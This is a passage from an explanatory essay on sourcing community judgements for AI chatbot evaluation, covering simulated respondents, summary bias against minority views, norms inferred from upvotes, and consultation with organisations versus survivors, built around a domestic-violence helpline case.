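The simulated Texans supported the project as often as real Americans supported data centres, but hardly any opposed it. Wu and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly, because Heatmap polled the whole country, did not ask about a specific proposal and offered no neutral option. The neutral option in the simulation could account for much of the difference. But the researchers did not poll real residents of either county, so nobody can tell whether half of Taylor County is really neutral or the model tends to choose the middle answer.

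They find the match on topics more encouraging, since both the simulated residents and the real voters worried about water and electricity. However, the model had just read a description of the project's energy use and environmental effects, which may have suggested those worries.

The choice of model also changed the results, so the simulations can't all match what real residents think. In Taylor County, 20 per cent of the residents simulated by GPT-5 expected the project to have positive economic effects, compared with 91 per cent of those simulated by Alibaba's Qwen-Max. About 40 per cent of GPT-5's simulated residents distrusted government oversight, while almost none of Qwen-Max's did.

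Wu and colleagues designed a way to correct for such errors but lacked the money to use it. They would have compared the simulated answers with a small real poll, measured the errors, and used them to put a range around later results. They say that simulated opinions may not substitute for those of the community and present the method as an early screening tool. They also suggest that it could help developers choose sites. That use is riskier, because a developer might pick the county with the least simulated opposition and learn how strong the real opposition is only after buying the land.

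An evaluator validating a simulation against real respondents should separately check the averages, the spread of answers and the results for small groups. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that models still do not closely reproduce human poll results and that their answers are too uniform, particularly on multiple-choice questions, though careful prompting sometimes helps.

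A language model can get the average nearly right even if it gives the same answer for everyone in a group. In the earlier weighting example, 70 per cent of villagers and 40 per cent of town-dwellers wanted a chatbot to ask questions first, which came to 58 per cent nationally. A model that gave everyone the majority view of their group would have every villager say yes and every town-dweller say no. Its national figure would be 60 per cent, the villagers' share of the population. This is close to the true figure, but the model's answers would leave out the 30 per cent of villagers who disagreed.

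Simulation is most tempting for small communities, where it is hard to find enough members to survey. An evaluator could simulate the 385 people needed for a five-point margin of error for less than five dollars, but that margin would only show how precisely the evaluator had measured the model's answers. If the model is wrong about the community, simulating more members will not fix the error. The evaluator needs answers from real members to correct it, and has to keep collecting them because the model can become outdated as people change their minds.

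It is safer to use simulated people to raise questions than to estimate percentages. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested the first use in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed the discussion live and suggested what absent stakeholders might say. Participants and facilitators found that it raised perspectives they had not considered, but they also found some of its contributions too general and worried about relying on it too much. A wrong guess does less harm here because the participants can reject it and nobody counts it as a vote.

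### Summaries of what people said

Language models already sort and summarise public comments on proposed regulations. According to *When Models Disagree* (2026), they are usually tested on whether they label each comment's position correctly, which does not show whether they preserve the range of arguments. Suppose 100 people oppose a rule, 90 because of its cost and 10 because it would shut out wheelchair users. A model that labels all 100 as opposed gets a perfect score even if its summary mentions only the cost.

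Zhu and colleagues tested whether summaries lose minority views. They asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives, and had 18 models summarise the answers. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A small model that the researchers had trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each participant's opinion, from 0 to 1.

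People who considered themselves in the minority scored lower with every model. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the human raters' five-point scale. When the researchers split people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

They also used software to find answers with unusual content, whether or not the people who wrote them felt unusual. For most models these answers scored lower too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. For example, one person who wrote that AI gave him a judgement-free space to talk about his trauma felt unusual, although many others also used AI for support. Another gave an unusual answer, about using AI to help ferment kombucha, without feeling unusual.

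The main weakness is that a model produced the scores, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings. Many of the participants who described themselves as in the minority wrote hesitantly, and the trained model may have given hesitant answers lower scores whatever the summary contained. The random split doesn't rule this out. Zhu and colleagues could have checked by asking some of the 2,000 participants to rate the summaries.

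A summary of 1,000 answers also has to leave out details that few policymakers need, such as the kombucha, but rarity is a poor guide to which details matter. In a national consultation, the former prisoners' rule about seeing a lawyer before a parole officer would look like an oddity, but ignoring it could do serious harm.

The Habermas Machine, described in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), provides evidence that models don't have to neglect minorities. Members of a small group first write down their opinions. One model drafts possible group statements (32, for example), and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the winning statement to the members, who write criticisms for a second round. In experiments, the first-round statements gave majority and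 minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, while the second-round statements gave the minority more than its proportional share.

The difference from Zhu's results may come from the size of the groups or from the predicted vote, which gives every member some influence over the statement. A model summarising 1,000 answers has no such rule. Several of Tessler's co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, also built the machine, so an independent test would be useful. Members can correct the system's predictions by ranking real statements and criticising the winner, which an ordinary summary doesn't allow.

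Prompting can also help. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses a method in which the model first works out how common each opinion is, which can improve coverage of minority views, though less reliably in smaller models than in larger ones. An organiser who cares about a particular community can more simply summarise its members' comments separately and ask some of them what is missing. Summarising separately might also improve the summaries, because Zhu and colleagues found that summary quality stopped rising once a model had about 100 opinions to work with.

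### Norms inferred from what a community accepts

Gerard and Volkova infer a community's norms from the posts that its members leave up, answer or upvote, without asking the members anything. They developed this method partly for eating-disorder support groups, where asking members to rate examples could retraumatise them.

The method turns each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a new post, it finds the most similar earlier posts (150 in the main tests) and the replies that the community accepted on them. A candidate reply gets a high score if its numbers are close to those of many of these replies. The researchers then train a chatbot to prefer high-scoring replies, using the scores in place of human choices.

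They tested the scores on seven Reddit forums where votes showed which of two replies members preferred. The method picked the preferred reply 57 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for a model trained on human preferences. The method generally did better where members agreed more strongly. For the eating-disorder groups and a set of Russian-language communities documenting a conflict, the three newer models acted as judges. According to the results table, they chose the method's chatbot over one trained only to imitate the community's posts in 54 to 58 per cent of comparisons.

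The method rewards replies that are typical of a community, which may not be the ones its members need. If people on a forum rarely ask a newcomer for missing details, the chatbot will learn not to ask either. If they praise one another for fasting, it will learn to do the same. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that the method reproduces harmful norms and that organised groups could manipulate it by voting together. They say acceptance describes what a community does and should not count as endorsement or consent.

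Gerard and Volkova also warn that the evidence comes only from people who are still active. Members who read without posting, marginalised members and those who have left contribute nothing to it, although the chatbot may affect them too. If a woman left a forum about violent partners because the replies frightened her, she would be missing from the data, but those replies would remain as examples of what the community accepts. Gerard and Volkova recommend consulting stakeholders before using the method in sensitive communities. An evaluator could begin with former members who have agreed to be contacted, since they may know what was wrong with the accepted replies.

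## The methods compared on one case

The woman who wrote to the chatbot in a mix of Hindi and English wanted to be safe without sending her husband to jail. An evaluator writing a rubric for replies to her could consult organisations, poll the country, survey women who have been in her position or bring some of them together to deliberate. Each method would probably add a different line to the rubric. The questions and rubric lines below are invented to show what each method is good for.

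Interviews with organisations draw on their staff's experience. The evaluator might ask a helpline counsellor, a legal-aid lawyer and a shelter manager, "When a woman tells you this, what do you say first, and what have you seen go wrong?" The evaluator could then turn their answers into the criterion "asks whether she can talk safely before giving any advice".

A national pollster needs a question that any adult can answer in half a minute. The pollster could show people the woman's message with two replies, one offering a counsellor and the other explaining protection orders, and ask which is better. If most chose the first, the rubric would include the criterion "mentions counselling before legal action". Most respondents would have to imagine being in the woman's position, and a few would be in a position like her husband's.

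To reach women who have been in her position, the evaluator could ask a helpline to pass on an anonymous questionnaire: "Think back to before you had told anyone. Which of these replies could you have used, and could either have made things worse?" The answers would probably show that a good reply should warn her before suggesting anything her husband might notice. Survivors raised the same worry in the survey by Prakash and colleagues.

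After a day with a lawyer and a counsellor, twelve of these women could answer a harder question: "When should the chatbot mention the law even though she hasn't asked about it?" Their answer would probably include a condition, such as "puts safety planning first unless she asks about the law or is in immediate danger". Safety planning means working out in advance how to stay safe, for example where to go and whom to call. An evaluator could also put any of these questions to a language model playing the women, but would only learn what the model predicts they would say.

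All the questions start from a concrete situation. In Samiksha, the Collective Intelligence Project found that terms such as "evals" and "judges" could seem distant to its partners, and that talking about the partners' own communities worked far better.

The rubric lines can conflict. A first reply that only asks whether the woman can talk safely would pass the organisations' line but fail the pollster's, because it doesn't mention counselling. Somebody would have to decide which line matters more in a first message.

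| | Organisations | National survey | Survey of affected women | Deliberating panel | Simulated women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the speakers | The evaluator picks organisations, which pick their representatives | Chance, or a panel company | The evaluator and the services that pass on invitations | A lottery or a recruiter, among women willing to attend | The evaluator, by writing the profiles |
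| Who authorised them | Usually nobody, unless members elect the leaders | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can correct them | Boards and funders; clients only if they have a vote or an effective complaints process | Nobody, once the answers are in | Nobody, unless the evaluator takes the results back to respondents | The other participants, during the discussion | Real women, if the evaluator asks them |
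| What the evaluator can ask | Open questions about risks, services and common mistakes | Short questions that need no background | Questions about experience, and choices between replies | Trade-offs and unfamiliar questions | Anything |
| Main source of error | A bias that the organisations share | Too few women in her position | Missing the women no service has reached | Small numbers, the briefing and confident speakers | The model's assumptions about the women |
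| Relative cost | Low | High for each affected woman reached | Medium | High per person | Very low |

Changing methods does little for authorisation, because women in violent marriages have no body that could appoint a spokesperson.

### How far off each method might be

Suppose 70 per cent of women in her position want a chatbot to help with safety planning before it raises legal steps, and the evaluator is trying to estimate this share. All figures in this example are invented.

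An estimate can go wrong in two ways. Bias is the amount by which a method misses on average, however many times the evaluator repeats it. Variance measures how much the results scatter from one repetition to the next. The two add up to the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Its square root is the typical error in percentage points.

- Five organisations each guess the share. They have a shared bias of 15 points, and their individual guesses also scatter with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging five guesses divides the variance by five, from 100 to 20. The mean squared error is 225 + 20 = 245, which makes the typical error about 16 points.
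- A national survey happens to include 20 of these women, with a bias of 5 points because some won't tell a pollster about the violence. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20, or 105 in squared percentage points. The mean squared error is 25 + 105 = 130, and the typical error about 11 points.
- A targeted survey reaches 200 of them through helplines and clinics, with a bias of 8 points because it misses women who have never contacted either. The mean squared error is 64 + 10.5 = 74.5, and the typical error about 9 points.

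The organisations give the largest error, and consulting more of them would hardly help, because that reduces only the variance of 20. With 50 organisations the mean squared error would be 225 + 2, and the typical error would still be 15 points. A bigger targeted survey would also be limited by its bias, which keeps the typical error from falling below 8 points. The national survey's error comes mainly from having so few of these women in its sample. If the pollster could survey 200 of them and the bias stayed at 5 points, the typical error would fall to 6 points, but they are hard to find.

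Now suppose the organisations' shared bias is only 5 points. Their mean squared error drops to 25 + 20 = 45 and their typical error to about 7 points. These errors are smaller than in either of the original surveys, and the method needs only a few interviews. The organisations are more accurate than the targeted survey as long as their shared bias is below about 7.4 points.

The evaluator can't tell from the organisations' answers whether their bias is 5 points or 15, because the guesses would agree with one another equally well in both cases. Only asking members can reveal the size of the bias, and even then the evaluator may underestimate it. The organisations and the targeted survey have both heard mainly from women who found help, so their errors may well be in the same direction. If the true figure is 70 per cent, the organisations guess 85 on average and the survey finds 78, the organisations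 will appear to be 7 points out when they are really 15 points out.

The deliberating panel doesn't fit this calculation, because it measures considered opinion. If six of the twelve women want safety planning first after deliberating, the panel's figure is 50 per cent, 20 points below the true share. Chance could explain much of that gap, since a random group of 12 would typically be off by about 13 points before any discussion. The rest may come from women changing their minds, which would be an error only if the evaluator wanted to know what women in this position think today.

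### When organisations and members answer the same question

Organisations that help women in violent marriages in India could plausibly share a bias, because so few of these women contact any service. *Factors associated with help-seeking by women facing intimate partner violence in India*, which analyses a national survey from 2019 to 2021, reports that 14.2 per cent of women who had faced physical or sexual violence from a partner had sought any help. *Help seeking behavior by women experiencing intimate partner violence in india* reports that below 1 per cent went to formal institutions, and that women more often look for help once the violence has become extreme or constant. A helpline, a shelter and a legal charity may therefore all know the severe cases best. The direction of the resulting bias is harder to guess, because women in the most danger might want to use the law sooner, or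 might be more afraid of what their husbands would do if they used it.

Researchers don't seem to have asked organisations and the people they serve the same question about an AI system. One of the closest comparisons comes from domestic-violence services in California. *How Do Survivors Define Success?* (Melbin, Jordan and Smyth, 2014) describes 46 workshops with more than 150 survivors and more than 185 practitioners, such as counsellors and case managers. Survivors described a moment when they had felt successful, and practitioners described one when a survivor they had worked with was successful.

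Leaving or altering the abusive relationship came up in 7 per cent of the survivors' stories, while separation from the abuser came up in 39 per cent of the practitioners'. Survivors talked mostly about family, achievements and ordinary life. One woman, who had left her abuser and entered a shelter 24 hours earlier, chose to talk about the day she graduated from high school. More than 90 per cent of the practitioners' stories took place in services, and practitioners struggled to think of others even when the facilitators prompted them.

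The pattern held in cities and rural areas, in the north and south of the state, and in workshops for particular ethnic communities. A shared bias would produce this consistency, and an evaluator who consulted ten more Californian services would probably have heard the same stories.

But the 32-point gap doesn't measure how badly practitioners would predict survivors' answers, because nobody asked them to guess what survivors would say. Survivors could also draw on their whole lives, whereas practitioners had only what they had seen of a client, mostly at work. Melbin and colleagues describe the project as exploratory and did not recruit representative samples. When practitioners later saw the results, they recognised them from their own work and explained that employers and funders expected them to concentrate on the violence, so they may have known more than their stories suggested. An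 evaluator consulting an organisation should therefore ask staff what clients would say, and ask separately what the staff think is best.

Other comparisons have found more agreement. Mengo, Casassa and colleagues (2023), in *Defining success for survivors of domestic violence*, report that survivors and service providers agreed on the main themes, including safety, healing and achievement. In Britain, Powell, Feder and colleagues (2022), in *Child and family-focused interventions for child maltreatment and domestic abuse*, asked survivors, practitioners and researchers which outcomes to measure in studies of family services. Ninety people in three separate panels took part in the survey on domestic abuse. Participants agreed much more than expected, so the team raised the threshold for keeping an outcome.

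Representatives of the three panels then met and voted for a final list of five:

- the child's emotional health and well-being
- feelings of safety
- the caregiver's emotional health and well-being
- family relationships
- freedom to go about daily life

The last of these was missing from the published evaluations, so involving survivors and practitioners changed what researchers would measure. But it is easier to agree that safety and family relationships both matter than to agree on what to do when they conflict, as they do for the woman in India. The list was short partly because practitioners and researchers worried about the burden of collecting new data. The process took place online, so Powell and colleagues did not reach the most marginalised survivors.

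Medicine offers a cleaner test. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, doctors looked at pairs of treatments that HIV patients had compared in an earlier study and predicted which treatment in each pair patients would prefer. Their predictions largely matched the patients' choices. For example, the longest life expectancy had a statistical weight of 0.74 in the patients' choices and 0.85 in the doctors' predictions, a difference well within the margin of error. *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care* also found considerable agreement within eight European countries among people with several chronic illnesses, their carers, professionals, and those who pay for or plan care. The groups mostly put enjoyment of life at the top and cost at the bottom, but they differed on some outcomes.

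The kind of contact organisations have with people may explain part of the difference between these results and the Californian ones. Most people under treatment for HIV see a doctor regularly, including when nothing is wrong, while a domestic-violence service tends to meet people in a crisis. If so, a clinic is a more reliable stand-in for its regular patients than a helpline is for women who have never called it. But the studies also used different kinds of question, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

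### Dividing the work

An evaluator can combine the methods by having organisations propose the topics, community members judge the replies and experts check the facts. Samiksha's partners followed roughly this order, though their expert stage was small. Prakash and colleagues also divided the judging between experts and survivors.

Organisations are good at listing topics because they have seen many cases, but the test messages should come from people who might send them. Prakash and colleagues took 431 questions from academic studies of abuse, and only 139 were even partly in a survivor's own words. They wrote the rest from descriptions. For instance, they turned the label "Spyware installed" into a question about how to tell whether an ex had put spyware on one's devices. A woman who has noticed only that her husband always knows where she has been might not phrase her question that way.

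Members also notice things that outsiders miss. Hamna and colleagues cite a study in which people living outside a region were more likely than locals to accept stereotyped depictions of it as representative. With the chatbot, an outsider might be satisfied with any reply in Hindi, while a woman who writes in a mix of languages could find formal Hindi as distant as English.

It helps to collect members' reasons as well as their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two chatbots politely ask what this means, and a rater prefers the longer reply. She objected to the other reply because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English, which she found dismissive. Someone who saw only her choice might conclude that she wanted more detail.

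Raters seldom object to faults they haven't seen, which was also a problem in STELA. Bell and colleagues therefore also use general statements about how AI should behave, which PRISM's participants wrote before talking to any chatbot. People who compared the results preferred a constitution drawn from both statements and choices to one that a language model had inferred from choices alone. An evaluator could similarly ask the women what a chatbot must never do before showing them any replies.

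The experts' stage matters even for the two replacement replies that the Collective Intelligence Project offered. One tells the woman that a protection order is different from sending her husband to jail. The order itself doesn't send him to jail, but under the 2005 law he can be imprisoned for up to a year if he breaches it. A woman who wants to keep her husband out of jail would need to know this, and a national sample or a panel of survivors might not notice that the reply leaves it out.

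The other reply directs her to 181, India's women's helpline. The Reporters' Collective's *Tuned Out* describes how journalists tested the helpline by presenting it with cases of abuse. Monika Tiwary, a counsellor at the charity Shakti Shalini, said that one responder heard the word "live-in" and decided the legal-aid authority should handle the case, but should first have tried to understand what help the woman needed. An evaluator should therefore have someone ring the number before rewarding a chatbot for recommending it.

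When experts and members disagree about a reply, the experts should be able to overrule the members if they say the advice is false or dangerous, but not if they merely think a woman ought to want something else.

### Separating what people want from what they predict

That distinction is hard to apply because a preference between two replies usually depends partly on a prediction. A woman may choose the helpline reply because she values talking to someone first, or because she expects the courts to be useless, and she could be wrong about the courts even if she knows what she wants.

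Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, made an early attempt to separate the two. The public set objectives for a chatbot in conversations about mental health, and experts wrote the rules that they predicted would achieve them. The process had five stages:

1. About 300 Americans took part in online dialogues and proposed good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 turned the statements with broad support across demographic groups into draft objectives.
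2. Seven mental-health experts refined the wording.
3. About 300 more people voted. An objective survived if more than 75 per cent supported it overall and more than 66 per cent did so in the least supportive demographic group.
4. Experts, again with help from GPT-4, produced between nine and 27 rules for each of three levels of risk. For each rule, they said whether it would help or hurt each objective.
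5. A language model graded chatbots' replies against the rules.

A rule's weight for one objective is the share of experts who think it would help minus the share who think it would hurt. Averaging this across all the objectives gives the rule's overall weight. The grader marks how well a reply follows each rule, from 1 (follows it) to −1 (breaks it), and the final score is the weighted average:

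score = sum of (grade × weight) ÷ sum of weights

If a reply follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

Between 96 and 98 per cent of the public supported each final set of objectives, compared with 76 per cent in an earlier process in which people voted on a policy for the chatbot's behaviour. Experts also rated 65 replies directly against the objectives, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the system's scores. This is a strong result for an automated grader, but experts supplied both the rules and the ratings. The correlation shows that the system can reproduce expert judgement, but does not show whether users were better off.

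The near-unanimous support is less impressive than it looks, partly because few people would oppose one of the objectives, that the user should feel validated and reassured. Konya and colleagues also suggest that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. Some disagreement may therefore remain about the rules, on which the public had no vote.

One of those rules tells the chatbot to avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as "You should just break up with your partner." The experts judged that the rule would help users avoid acting on impulse. It might suit the woman in India, who didn't ask whether to leave her husband. But if his violence were getting worse, deciding whether to raise the subject anyway would mean weighing her safety against her right to make up her own mind. That decision is partly about values, and under this method the experts would make it.

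The formula also contains some unstated value judgements. The public ranked the objectives, but the score gives them all equal weight. If objectives conflict, a rule that serves several minor ones can score higher than a rule that serves the one people care about most.

The sample was another weakness. It matched the country on age, gender and party, but 29 per cent of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10 per cent in a national poll. It also represented the public as a whole, so people who had been through a mental-health crisis had no more say than anyone else in what a chatbot should do during one.

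Konya and colleagues also asked the experts whether they personally supported each rule and, separately, whether it would serve the objectives. Personal support had a weak negative correlation (−0.17) with how useful a rule was for predicting the experts' ratings of replies, while the judgement about objectives had a weak positive one (0.23). These figures rest on only 65 replies, but they fit the Californian case, in which practitioners who described success in their own terms told stories unlike the survivors'.

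To judge the chatbot's reply, an evaluator could ask women who have left violent marriages what they had most wanted at the time, and which goal should take priority if safety conflicted with keeping the family together or the husband out of jail. Counsellors and lawyers could then predict which replies would achieve what the women wanted, and the evaluator could set the weights according to the women's priorities. The women should also see the finished rules before anyone uses them to score a chatbot, because they may know why a rule that looks sensible to a lawyer would fail in their homes.
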